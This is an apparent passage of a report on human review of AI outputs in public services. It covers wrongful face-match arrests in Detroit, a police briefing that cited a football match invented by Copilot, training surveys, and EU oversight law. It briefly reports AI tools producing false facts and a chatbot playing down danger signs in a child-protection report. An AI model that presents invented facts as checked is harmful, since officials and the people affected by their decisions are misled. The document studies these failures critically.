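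A witness's identification is weaker evidence when software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the thief. As an invented example, suppose witnesses pick the real thief from six photographs 60% of the time. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the thief than the other five people do, witnesses might pick him 10% of the time. A guilty suspect is then six times as likely to be picked as an innocent one, so an identification would raise a 50% suspicion to about 86%. But if software found the innocent suspect by searching a large database for faces like the thief's, witnesses might pick him 50% of the time. A guilty suspect is then only 1.2 times as likely to be picked, and an identification would raise the suspicion from 50% to about 55%.

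The magistrate who approved the arrest warrant could have refused it. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time, and the lawsuit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving information out of the application. If the allegation is right, even a magistrate who knew all about face matching would have lacked the facts needed to doubt this match.

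The city paid Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. It admitted no liability in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), but it agreed to new rules. The ACLU of Michigan lists the main ones:

- Police may not arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match and a photo lineup that directly follows it.
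- They may not hold a lineup on the basis of a match unless independent and reliable evidence also links the suspect to the crime.
- Officers receive training in the technology's risks, including its higher rate of misidentification for people of colour.
- The police audit every case since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The staff who run the searches must also tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that makes a result less reliable, as the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* explains. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

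The most important change in the settlement is probably the lineup rule, which requires police to have separate evidence before they show a witness any photographs. Detroit already barred arrests based solely on a match, but Metro Times reports that police made wrongful arrests even under that policy. Those arrested included Porcha Woodruff, who was visibly pregnant, although the real culprit had not been. A lineup would have satisfied the older rule on paper because it gave police a second piece of evidence, even though that evidence came from the same match.

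Training may help too. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a summary of an inspection by the British police inspectorate, reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a possible face match. But nothing on the ACLU of Michigan's list would measure whether trained officers in Detroit reject more false matches. The audit covers cases in which police obtained a warrant, so it cannot count the false matches that detectives checked and dropped. The department could find out more by testing some detectives before the course and others after it, on both true and false matches.

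### A football match that never took place

In November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without away supporters. The city's safety advisory group, where the police, the council and others discuss safety at events, had advised against giving the Israeli club any tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam a year earlier.

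A written police report to the safety advisory group described a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham on 9 November 2023 that never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the chief inspector of constabulary's preliminary findings. A member of the force told his inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Somebody had mistaken generated text for a checked fact, and checking it against a list of past fixtures would have exposed the mistake.

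The invented match did not cause the original decision, because the advisory group decided on the ban on 16 October and the report was for a meeting on 24 October, where the group was to consider the matter afresh. The IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, says the later briefing "underpinned" the ban, but it can only have underpinned the decision to keep it.

Copilot may have influenced the original decision in another way. The Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) says that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. The committee based its account of Copilot's role partly on confidential evidence, so outsiders cannot check which claims came from the search.

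Cooke found seven other errors in the report of 24 October. According to the report, Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". The Dutch police told inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently at the hands of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000. The Dutch police said they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. That mistake could easily have happened without AI. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, had affected the force's assessment.

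Several people could have caught the errors. Some of the material never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The advisory group accepted the police account with little challenge, and the Home Affairs Committee doubted that such groups were equipped to do more.

None of these readers had an obvious reason to suspect Copilot, because they received a police report. The committee saw evidence that the person who used Copilot had no authorisation and did not at first tell senior officers. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in December that the false match came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search. He corrected this in writing a few days later. Training on the faults of chatbots might have helped the person who ran the search, but it would not have helped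 readers who did not know that the text came from a chatbot.

West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate's final report, published in September, recommends that chief constables set up quality checks on intelligence produced with AI. It also recommends new guidance for members of advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have a person verify the output. These recommendations are too recent for their effect to be known. A ban on AI would not have corrected the figure from Paris, and checks will work only if staff cannot bypass them as they bypassed the intelligence unit.

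The IOPC is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

### Knowledge and authority

If everyone in these cases had understood the outputs, the false football match would probably not have reached the Birmingham report, because a researcher who knew that Copilot invents facts would have had good reason to look it up. The ban might have gone ahead anyway, since the police had other grounds for concern, including intelligence that some local people were planning to arm themselves. In Detroit, a detective who understood facial recognition matches might have looked for independent evidence, but he would also have needed to include the weaknesses of the match in the warrant application.

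Robodebt comes close to a real test of this idea, because some officials did understand the problem. Mason knew in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but he could not stop another department's proposal. People with more power either did not receive the legal advice or chose not to pass it on. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) recounts that the royal commission found the in-house legal teams "compromised". The commission also found that pressure on a government lawyer had influenced later, incorrect advice in the scheme's favour. These officials needed someone outside the two departments who could see the original advice and suspend the debt notices, and a lesson on averages would not have helped them.

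The benefits officer could be in a similar position. If she reports that 85% of the tool's flags are wrong and her manager tells her to stop the payments anyway, more training will only make her more certain that he is wrong. The agency would need a rule that lets her pause a case, and someone other than her manager to hear the dispute.

### Cases that nobody investigates

Nobody holds an inquiry when a caseworker correctly dismisses a mistaken AI flag. Inquiries therefore show how review failed in particular cases, but not how often it fails. For example, the ACLU of Maryland argues that warnings do not prevent wrongful arrests, because in most of the known cases police had been warned about the limits of face matches and made the arrest anyway. Those cases cannot include any in which a warning prevented a wrongful arrest.

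Suppose police receive 1,000 false matches, each with a warning, and heed all but ten of the warnings. They arrest ten innocent people, each after an officer has seen a warning. If police had ignored every warning, they would have made 1,000 wrongful arrests, again all after a warning. The share of wrongful arrests that followed a warning is 100% in both cases, although in the first the warnings prevented 99% of them. The known arrests do show that a warning is not enough on its own. To find out how much warnings help, researchers would have to count the false matches that led to no arrest, or compare officers who received a warning with officers who did not.

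Hindsight is a further difficulty. Anyone who reads about the West Ham match today already knows that it never took place, and wonders how the police could have missed this. The officers had a long report in which the match was one claim among many, and nothing marked it as doubtful. Cooke's inspectors had about 200 documents and 20 interviews, and the press had already reported the mistake.

A police force could measure how hard such a mistake is to spot by putting one invented match in a realistic briefing and giving it to officers. If most officers found it without also rejecting real matches, the Birmingham error would look like carelessness. If most missed it, the force would do better to have someone check every factual claim against a source before a briefing goes out.

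## Surveys and evaluations of capacity building

Inquiries usually begin after a serious failure. To find out whether an ordinary office can check AI outputs, researchers mostly survey its staff or interview them at length.

A reviewer's ability to catch wrong outputs depends partly on her skill with the particular tool. She also needs time for each case, access to the underlying records, and the authority to delay or reject an output. Her organisation has to arrange cover when she is away, give her a way to raise concerns, and tell her how past cases turned out. If one of these is missing, the rest may achieve little. For example, an officer who reads wage records expertly will still miss wrong flags if she has only four minutes for each claim.

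### How social workers use risk tools

*From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) reports interviews with 13 people working in children's services at three sites in Britain and one in the United States. One British tool raised flags when a child's records met fixed criteria. Another, intended for two of the sites, produced a two-page brief on the child's history and risks. The American tool gave each case a risk score.

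Nine of the 13 people described combining the tool with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Five ignored the tool, and one deferred to it in an imaginary case. Two people are counted twice because they fitted two of these descriptions. Snow found five differences between those who combined the tool with their judgment and those who ignored it.

| Condition | People who combined tool and judgment | People who ignored the tool |
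|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the tool | Could name many of its data sources and what it predicted | Knew little about its data or how it worked |
| View of human judgment | Accepted that people miss things and have biases | Thought human judgment superior |
| Value of the tool | Expected to work faster or miss less | Thought it added nothing |
| Chance to change the tool | Had often been able to suggest improvements | Felt they had no influence |
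| Fit with expectations | Often found that it confirmed their own views | Had seen scores that made no sense to them |

Snow stresses that these patterns were common but not universal. The direction of causation is also unclear, because someone who finds a tool useless has little reason to learn how it works. Five of the 13 were not using the tool at the time, so they could only describe what they expected to do.

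Snow sees the last condition as a form of confirmation bias rather than a good reason for using a tool. A social worker who accepts only the scores she already agreed with gains confidence from the tool but nothing else.

Combining a tool with judgment does not guarantee good decisions either. Seven of the nine people who did so showed signs of bias when Snow gave them imaginary cases. She had no record of what happened to real children, so the interviews cannot show which group made fewer mistakes.

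### What reviewers have and lack

Snow found that people with the same training on the same tool understood it very differently. When asked how the tool produced its score, one person answered "I have no clue". Some distrusted the AI tools because they assumed that software could not use written case notes, although both tools did. An organisation that counted only completed courses would miss these differences.

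Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who mainly work with information) and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with generative AI. The workers gave time pressure as one reason for not thinking critically about the results.

An organisation may also decide that it cannot afford any reviewers. FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors. Speaking at a conference in October 2026, he said he would let AI agents work unsupervised only with minimal privileges and on well-protected networks. He was speaking for himself and seems to have had mainly IT systems in mind. But if a benefits agency took the same view,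 teaching its officers to read flags would be pointless, because they would have no flags to review.

Snow's interviews also show why reviewers need current records and a way to report faults. The British flagging tool often used old data. One woman visited a school to discuss a child it had flagged and learned that the child had died. She kept reporting the problem, saw no improvement and came to ignore the tool. Another user joined a pilot project to make the tool's data more current. She used the flags to decide which children to ask about, then gave partner organisations two weeks to gather up-to-date information. Both women knew the tool's weakness, but the second had a way to work around it and some hope that it would improve.

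The contrast between the two women's experiences supports a recommendation by Gary Barret, a US State Department official, though two cases are slim evidence and the women may have differed in temperament. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Look Beyond AI Pilots to Build Mission-Ready Capabilities* (2026) reports that Barret wants agencies to keep collecting comments from staff and to pass them to the people who can change a tool.

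Staff authority to reject an output is useful only if staff also have some reason to look at it. At one of Snow's British sites, neither interviewee used the tool because nobody required them to, so it could neither mislead nor inform them. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials disagreed about whether caseworkers had any discretion. An agency could avoid both extremes by requiring officers to open each flag, letting them overrule it, and asking them to note which document persuaded them.

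Researchers pay little attention to cover for absences. Bruno Bossola, the chief technology officer of a software security company, argues that every AI system needs a named owner and a qualified substitute, both with access to the evidence and the authority to delay a decision. This is opinion, but simple arithmetic supports it. If the benefits agency's 585 flags were a year's work and the careful officer were away for six weeks, about 57 wrong flags would arrive in her absence. She would have let through about 23, while a substitute who approved everything would let through all 57.

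Bossola suggests a test in which the organisation gives the substitute an AI-written handover with a plausible omission, and she has to investigate using the records actually available. Managers watch whether she can find the original record, whether she is allowed to stop further action, and how long the check takes. If checking takes more time than the staff have, he would narrow what the system does.

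Feedback on outcomes can mislead reviewers when it consists of a few memorable failures. In one of Snow's imaginary cases, a tool rated a boy as low risk apart from concerns about his school attendance. A week earlier, staff had mistakenly closed an almost identical case in which the child was being abused. Several people said this would make them more cautious about the boy's case. Snow interprets their response as recall bias, which means giving too much weight to an example that comes easily to mind, but she concedes that some of it could be reasonable learning from evidence.

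The benefits officer would face the same temptation if she heard about one of the ten frauds among the 9,415 unflagged claims. She would learn almost nothing from it about the next unflagged claim, but it might lead her to suspect dozens of honest people. She would learn more from a random sample of unflagged claims, even if it contained no fraud.

### What councils and civil servants report

Interviews can show how a shortage of time or skill affects a reviewer, but researchers need surveys to estimate how common these shortages are. The Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025) reports a survey of English councils conducted between December 2024 and February 2025. The barriers to deploying AI that councils named most often were a lack of funding (62%), staff capabilities (56%) and staff capacity (52%).

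Only 104 of the 317 councils replied, and the association warns that they may not represent the rest. About 31 of the 104 had not updated their answers from its earlier survey, so the association reused those answers. If all 104 answered the question about barriers, about 58 of them lacked staff capabilities. The share among all English councils could then be anywhere from 18%, if no other council had the problem, to 85%, if every other council did.

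The association sent the survey to heads of IT and other senior officers, and asked about barriers to deploying AI. A council's difficulty in hiring people to install a system may have little to do with how well its caseworkers read the outputs. Most councils using or exploring AI (83%) were working with tools that generate text or images, and only 20% had adopted tools that make predictions. The 56% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many councils have staff who would misread a risk score.

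Among councils that had bought or were buying AI from outside suppliers, 58% said that understanding how to evaluate products was a barrier to a moderate or great extent. If nobody at a council can judge whether a tool works, its caseworkers are unlikely to learn how often the tool is wrong.

The County Councils Network's *County Spotlight shines a light on how councils are embracing technology* reports that almost nine in ten of England's largest councils use AI, and that these councils blame a lack of staff capacity, funding and training for slowing its spread. *AI Readiness of UK LAs 2025* (2025), however, finds that several smaller councils did better than expected and some well-resourced ones did worse. It attributes the differences to leadership, governance and the ability to handle data.

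Surveys of public servants also concentrate on adoption. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) describes a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. The survey scored each country on its public servants' enthusiasm for AI, their confidence and support in using it, their access to approved tools and clear guidance, their use of it in everyday work, and their access to training. A country could score well on all five even if its public servants accepted most wrong AI outputs.

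In late 2025, 37% of public-sector workers in the United States told the polling company Gallup that their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector. Blake (2026), in *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*, misreported this as only 37% of public-sector organisations having a strategy. Gallup had counted workers, and some who answered "no" may not have known about their organisation's strategy. A strategy that staff don't know about helps someone reviewing AI outputs little more than having none, but the organisation would only have to tell its staff about it rather than write one.

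### Training 250,000 public servants

InnovateUS, a non-profit, runs free courses and workshops for government staff across the United States. It has trained more than 250,000 people, though some of its teaching covers data analysis and design as well as AI. In October 2026 its Observatory of Public Sector AI published its first report, which covers two years of surveys, from June 2024 to May 2026. Participants filled in 106,300 of them before a course and 67,002 after one.

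Before the introductory course, 51% of participants had never tried generative AI, and another 14% had tried it only in private. Among those who did not use it, 28% thought it irrelevant to their job, 23% did not know how to use it, and 19% were unsure whether they were allowed to. Of the managers who did not use AI, 22% were also unsure about permission, so an employee who asked one of them might not have got a clear answer.

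Participants reported more knowledge and confidence after the courses. Those who began with no knowledge of AI reported the largest gains in knowledge, and those who began without confidence also reported large improvements. Participants with high confidence intended to use AI for an average of 3.8 kinds of task, compared with 1.5 for those with low confidence.

The report compares the same people's answers before and after a course, which is a strength. There were only 63 responses after courses for every 100 before, so comparing overall averages could have shown a rise merely because less confident people had dropped out. But matching answers cannot show what the people who dropped out had learned. Beginners would also tend to show the largest gains even from a mediocre course, since someone at the bottom of a scale can only move up.

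Noveck explains in *تبنّي الذكاء الاصطناعي في الدوائر الحكومية الأميركية... عقبات وآفاق*, the Arabic version of an article for Fast Company magazine, that participation in the surveys was voluntary and the sample does not represent the whole workforce. The surveys measured what people said about their knowledge, confidence and intentions straight after training, not how much they remembered later, how accurate their work was, or whether services improved.

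InnovateUS acknowledges this gap. In Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu call the findings on confidence encouraging, but write that "the bigger question" is whether learning changes everyday work and improves services. They also describe a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, with no AI training, who used ChatGPT to help draft a court report and did not notice that it had played down signs of danger. Training might have helped, but one case cannot show that it would have, and many of the trained doctors in the Lahore trials also followed bad advice.

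Wider use of AI without better checking could increase the number of errors people accept. Suppose a course leads an employee to use AI for 3.8 kinds of task instead of 1.5, with equally many outputs in each and the same share of them wrong. She would have about two and a half times as many wrong outputs to catch. If she used to catch half of them, she would now have to catch about 80% to keep the number she accepts from rising.

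### Four levels of evaluation

In 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick, an American researcher, proposed a four-level scheme for evaluating training, which many organisations still use. *Reaction* is what participants think of the course, and *learning* is the knowledge, skill or attitude they take from it. *Behaviour* is what they do differently at work, and *results* are the effects on the organisation and the people it serves. The table applies the scheme to the benefits officer and shows what several programmes measured.

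| Level | What it would mean for the benefits officer | What programmes measured |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | She thinks the course was useful | Often a form at the end of a course |
| Learning | She can explain why only 15% of flags are right | InnovateUS: self-reported knowledge, confidence and intentions |
| Behaviour | Months later, she still opens the wage record before upholding a flag | LSE and Protiviti: reported use of AI by trained and untrained employees |
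| Results | Fewer honest claimants lose payments, and no more frauds get through | Pennsylvania: time that trained employees said they saved |

A good score at one level does not guarantee a good score at the next. The officer may enjoy a course that teaches her nothing, or learn to check wage records and then have no time to do it. An evaluator who finds no improvement in results should check the other levels to see whether the teaching failed or something in the office stopped the officer from using what she learned.

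Pennsylvania trained 175 state employees to use ChatGPT, and they reported saving an average of 95 minutes on days when they used it. Time saved is a result in Kirkpatrick's sense, but it does not measure the quality of the work. An employee who accepts a summary without opening the original document will save more time than one who checks it. Barret, who estimates that his department's own chatbot saves users about two hours a week, warns against treating time saved as the only measure of success.

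LSE and Protiviti's *AI at work* (2026) reports a survey of 3,001 professional employees. Of those with AI training, 93% used AI at work, compared with 50% of those without. Trained employees also said they saved 22% of their working hours, against 13% for untrained employees. Part of the 43-point gap in AI use may come from access to tools, because the gap was only 18 points (96% against 78%) where employers provided them. Keen users may also be more likely to sign up for training. The survey's figures on AI use and time saved do not measure how many wrong outputs employees accepted.

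More generally, results are rarely measured. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) found that US states were progressing quickly on governance and experiments but not yet systematically measuring the impact of AI.

### What people can and cannot report

Staff are the best source on what they believe, so surveys can find beliefs that discourage them from using AI tools or questioning their output. FedScoop's *Federal AI adoption metrics miss the human factor* describes a State Department employee who asked whether she or he was allowed to use the department's chatbot, even though it was on the staff homepage. The employee had permission but did not know it. Similarly, an officer who believes her manager will punish her for questioning a flag will probably keep quiet, even if she is wrong about the manager.

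The same commentary suggests asking federal employees whether they can raise concerns about AI errors without negative consequences, and whether they know how to verify what AI produces. Answers to the first question would be useful even if some fears were groundless, but answers to the second are harder to interpret because someone who does not know how to check an output may not realise it. A course can also change how people judge themselves. An officer who rated her knowledge of risk scores at 7 out of 10 before a course might learn about base rates, see how much she had been missing, and rate herself at 6 afterwards.

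People do not always describe their own behaviour accurately either. One of Snow's interviewees said that even five flags would not guide her decision. Snow later described a child whom the tool had given five flags but who had raised no concerns during the interviewee's own contact with the child, and the interviewee said she would investigate at once. Snow thinks her answer may reflect caution about a child's safety more than deference to the tool. Either way, a questionnaire that asked only how much the flags influenced her would have recorded the wrong answer.

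In Lee and colleagues' survey, people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. A course that mainly raised trust in AI could therefore reduce checking, and one that improved people's knowledge of their own field might increase it. But the survey shows only an association, and thinking less critically may be sensible when the AI is good at the task. Self-confidence can also lead people to reject good advice, as fact-checkers did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

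Lee and colleagues showed people examples of what critical thinking might involve, then asked whether they believed they had done it. They had no independent record of which outputs were wrong. Two employees could both report checking everything, even if one opened every source and the other only reread the text. The second would catch awkward sentences but would probably miss an invented court case.

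Noveck suggests linking training records to administrative data on case accuracy and application errors, with privacy safeguards. Simply comparing trained and untrained offices could still give misleading results, because well-run offices may sign up first. An agency that cannot train everyone at once could avoid this problem by randomly choosing who trains first, then comparing how the two groups judge planted outputs before the second group takes the course.

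## What laws and official guidance ask of reviewers

Organisations largely decide for themselves how to train and test their reviewers, but the European Union's AI Act sets some minimum duties. These duties apply to providers, which develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and to deployers, which use them.

The most general duty is in Article 4, on AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) rewrote it with effect from 27 July 2026. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the literacy requirements as "softened".

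Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the old and new versions of the Act's AI literacy requirement. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff working with AI had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They now must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

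The old wording referred to a result, sufficient literacy, although it did not guarantee that result either. Suppose the benefits agency gives its officers an online course, and half of them still think a flagged claim is 95% likely to be fraudulent. Under the old wording, an inspector could have asked whether their literacy was sufficient. The agency can now answer that it offered a course, although its measures must still take account of what staff already know and how they will use the system. The European Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply, which could set a higher standard if they include checks on what people learned.

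### Duties for high-risk systems

Other duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, help deployers interpret its outputs |
| 14 | Mainly the provider | A system that reviewers can understand, interpret correctly, override and stop, while remaining aware of automation bias |
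| 26 | Deployer | Reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | An assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before first use, including a description of human oversight |

None of these articles requires anyone to measure how many wrong or right outputs reviewers reject. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and a regulator could interpret this as requiring evidence. But a provider might argue that clear documentation, a warning about automation bias and a stop button are enough.

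The experiments give little reason to think that awareness of automation bias is enough. In Vered and colleagues' study, people knew about the AI's limitations and still followed its incorrect advice. Article 26 is more promising because it refers to competence as well as training. An agency could use a certificate to show that an officer was trained, but to show that she was competent it would need evidence of how well she judges flags. The article does not specify what evidence would be enough.

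A provider can also follow Article 13 without giving the officer the figure she most needs. In the instructions for the benefits tool, the provider could correctly state its 95% accuracy but leave out that only 15% of its flags are right, because the provider may not know how common fraud is among this agency's claims.

The Omnibus also postponed these duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028. An Annex III system on the market before December 2027 will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies it, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that bought a tool in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half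 years before the duties applied to it.

### When human involvement counts

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank or agency might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case of this kind in December 2023. The German company SCHUFA sold credit scores to banks, whose employees formally decided on the loans. According to Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, the court found that the employees' involvement was not meaningful because they systematically relied on the score, so it treated the score as an automated decision.

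*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making was in the second group. Its 2021 version required a human to make the final decision when a federal decision was likely to have a high or very high impact, but that requirement did not specify what the person had to know or check.

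The seven policies on meaningful input came closer to describing what a reviewer must be able to do. Taken together, they suggested that reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information rather than depend on its advice. None defined "meaningful" precisely.

Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is in effect automated. This could encourage reviewers to disagree for the sake of it. Suppose an inspector expected the benefits officer to overrule the tool on at least 10% of the 10,000 claims, or 1,000. The tool is wrong about only 505, so even an officer who caught every mistake would have to overturn 495 correct outputs.

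The law can also restrict arrangements that improve accuracy. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people and the AI did best when the AI alone decided the cases where it was confident. Barot discusses a similar design, in which an algorithm assigns each case to either a person or the system. This avoids the problem of people trusting the system too much or too little, but in her view it meets the requirements of the GDPR and the AI Act only if the organisation adds further layers of human intervention.

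These laws also serve purposes other than accuracy. A claimant may have an unusual reason for a gap in her wage records, and a person can consider it even if the tool's designers did not foresee it.

### Practical advice from regulators

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more detailed advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The document describes what reviewers need in order to do their job, but does not interpret the law.

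Its advice on training is more specific than Article 4's. Reviewers should see examples of the system's failures, learn how to respond to them, and know whether to watch more carefully for false positives or false negatives. The paper cites Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, which supports practising on failures, although the practice helped only with the kind of failure people had practised on.

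The EDPS also warns that reviewers may have formal authority that they can't exercise in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under Article 26, an inspector at such an office would need to ask what happened to advisers who had overridden the algorithm, because their job descriptions would look satisfactory.

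An employer can influence reviewers without prohibiting anything. The EDPS describes a study by the JRC, the European Commission's research service, which included experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Training on bias might not change this if employees believed their manager wanted the unfair result.

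To find such problems, the EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover the reviewers as well as the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that the high rate may reflect trust in the tool but thinks it raises doubts about whether officers exercised their own judgment. Settling those doubts would require data on how often the recommendations were right.

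When there are too many outputs to review them all, an organisation can check a sample and look at more of the risky or uncertain ones. The EDPS points out that the harm may already have happened by the time someone checks, and that a person whose case is not in the sample gets no protection. An agency could reduce the first problem by holding the sampled decisions until a reviewer has seen them, but people outside the sample would still be unprotected.

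The EDPS also suggests having two people review important decisions, either one after the other or in parallel without knowing each other's answers.

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, nobody may act on an identification made by some biometric systems unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities if it considers the requirement disproportionate. Suppose each of two reviewers rejects 60% of wrong matches and 5% of right ones. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would reject 84% of wrong matches (1 − 0.4²) and about 10% of right ones (1 − 0.95²). If they both looked at the same blurred photograph, they would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second check would help less.

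The EDPS recommends occasionally giving reviewers simulated problems to keep them alert when errors are rare. Its example is airports, which add false threats to X-ray images. This is close to measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch, although the paper presents it mainly as a way to hold their attention.

The French data protection authority's research laboratory has concentrated on how to combine a person's judgment with a system's. In her review for the laboratory, Barot compares five arrangements:

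- The system makes a suggestion before the person decides.
- The system raises an alert about a possible risk, and the person checks it.
- The person considers a decision first, then sees the system's suggestion.
- An algorithm chooses whether the person or the system decides.
- The person and the system judge independently, and a third party settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing whose answer is whose.

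Barot thinks the third and fifth best allow people to use their own judgment, as long as they have not already made up their minds. The fifth may be safer, because the people who judged first in Agudo and colleagues' study lost most of the benefit once they saw the AI's wrong assessment.

Barot also argues that deployers and designers should share responsibility for decisions that people make with AI. A reviewer who expects to be blamed for departing from a system's recommendation has a strong reason to accept it, even if she has the formal power to reject it.

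### Green's case against oversight policies

Green accepts that better training and procedures may help reviewers, but thinks governments are wrong to assume that human oversight works. He makes two main criticisms of the policies he surveyed.

His first point is that people cannot do what the policies require of them. He cites a large body of research in which people followed wrong advice, overruled correct advice or trusted a system more because it provided explanations. In one example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

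Green traces these results to a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation usually adopts an automated system because it performs better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check it. Green thinks it is harder to judge whether an algorithm's prediction is good than to make a prediction oneself. He concludes that training can reduce automation bias but cannot eliminate it.

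This argument is strongest when the reviewer has only the information the tool used, and weaker when she can check something the tool could not, as the Colorado child protection teams did when they combined the tool's scores with the new allegation. That trial appeared after Green's article, as did the Wisconsin court trial, in which the judge did better than the tool would have done alone. The later evidence counts against the idea that people nearly always make a tool's recommendations worse, though it does not show that oversight usually works.

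Green also argues that oversight policies make faulty tools seem acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing if they used their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

Green finds this reasoning contradictory. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show it to judges if it is not allowed to change any. He thinks the court should have decided whether the tool was good enough and whether it was right for such a tool to alter a sentence. Instead, the court relied on judges to correct for the tool's weaknesses.

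A defender of the court could argue that a judge may legitimately use a score to support a conclusion reached on other grounds. Used this way, the score would make little difference to the outcome, and the benefits the court expected from better predictions would be small.

Green argues that oversight policies also make it easier to shift blame, because agency leaders and vendors can take credit for the algorithm when things go well and blame the reviewer when they go badly. Madeleine Elish calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", because the reviewer takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone takes the impact and protects the driver.

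Green's main example is Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit. The companies behind the facial recognition system blamed its users. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a "horrible investigation". The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined.

Green admits that the investigation was poor, but also reports that the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Of 100 matches, then, 96 would be wrong and four right. Even a detective as careful as the benefits officer, rejecting 60% of the wrong matches and 5% of the right ones, would keep about 38 wrong matches and four right ones. Only about 9% of the remaining matches would be correct. The chief and the vendors were responsible for putting such a system into use, and disciplining detectives would not change that.

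Finally, Green argues that some uses of AI would be unjust even with perfect reviewers. A reviewer who corrected every false face match would make police surveillance more accurate, but wouldn't address objections to the surveillance itself. Good oversight could then make those objections harder to argue.

### Putting the burden of proof on the agency

Green's alternative is "institutional oversight". He would have governments presume that human oversight of an algorithm does not work until the agency proposing it has shown otherwise. For important decisions, the agency would go through these steps before using the algorithm:

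1. Rule out uses that would violate basic rights however accurate the algorithm was.
2. Assess how much individual discretion the decision requires, and whether tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair for this purpose.
3. Run experiments on how people use the algorithm, first with lay people and then with the staff who would work with it.
4. Plan how to monitor its use, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.
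5. Publish the evidence and wait for approval by the public or an elected body.

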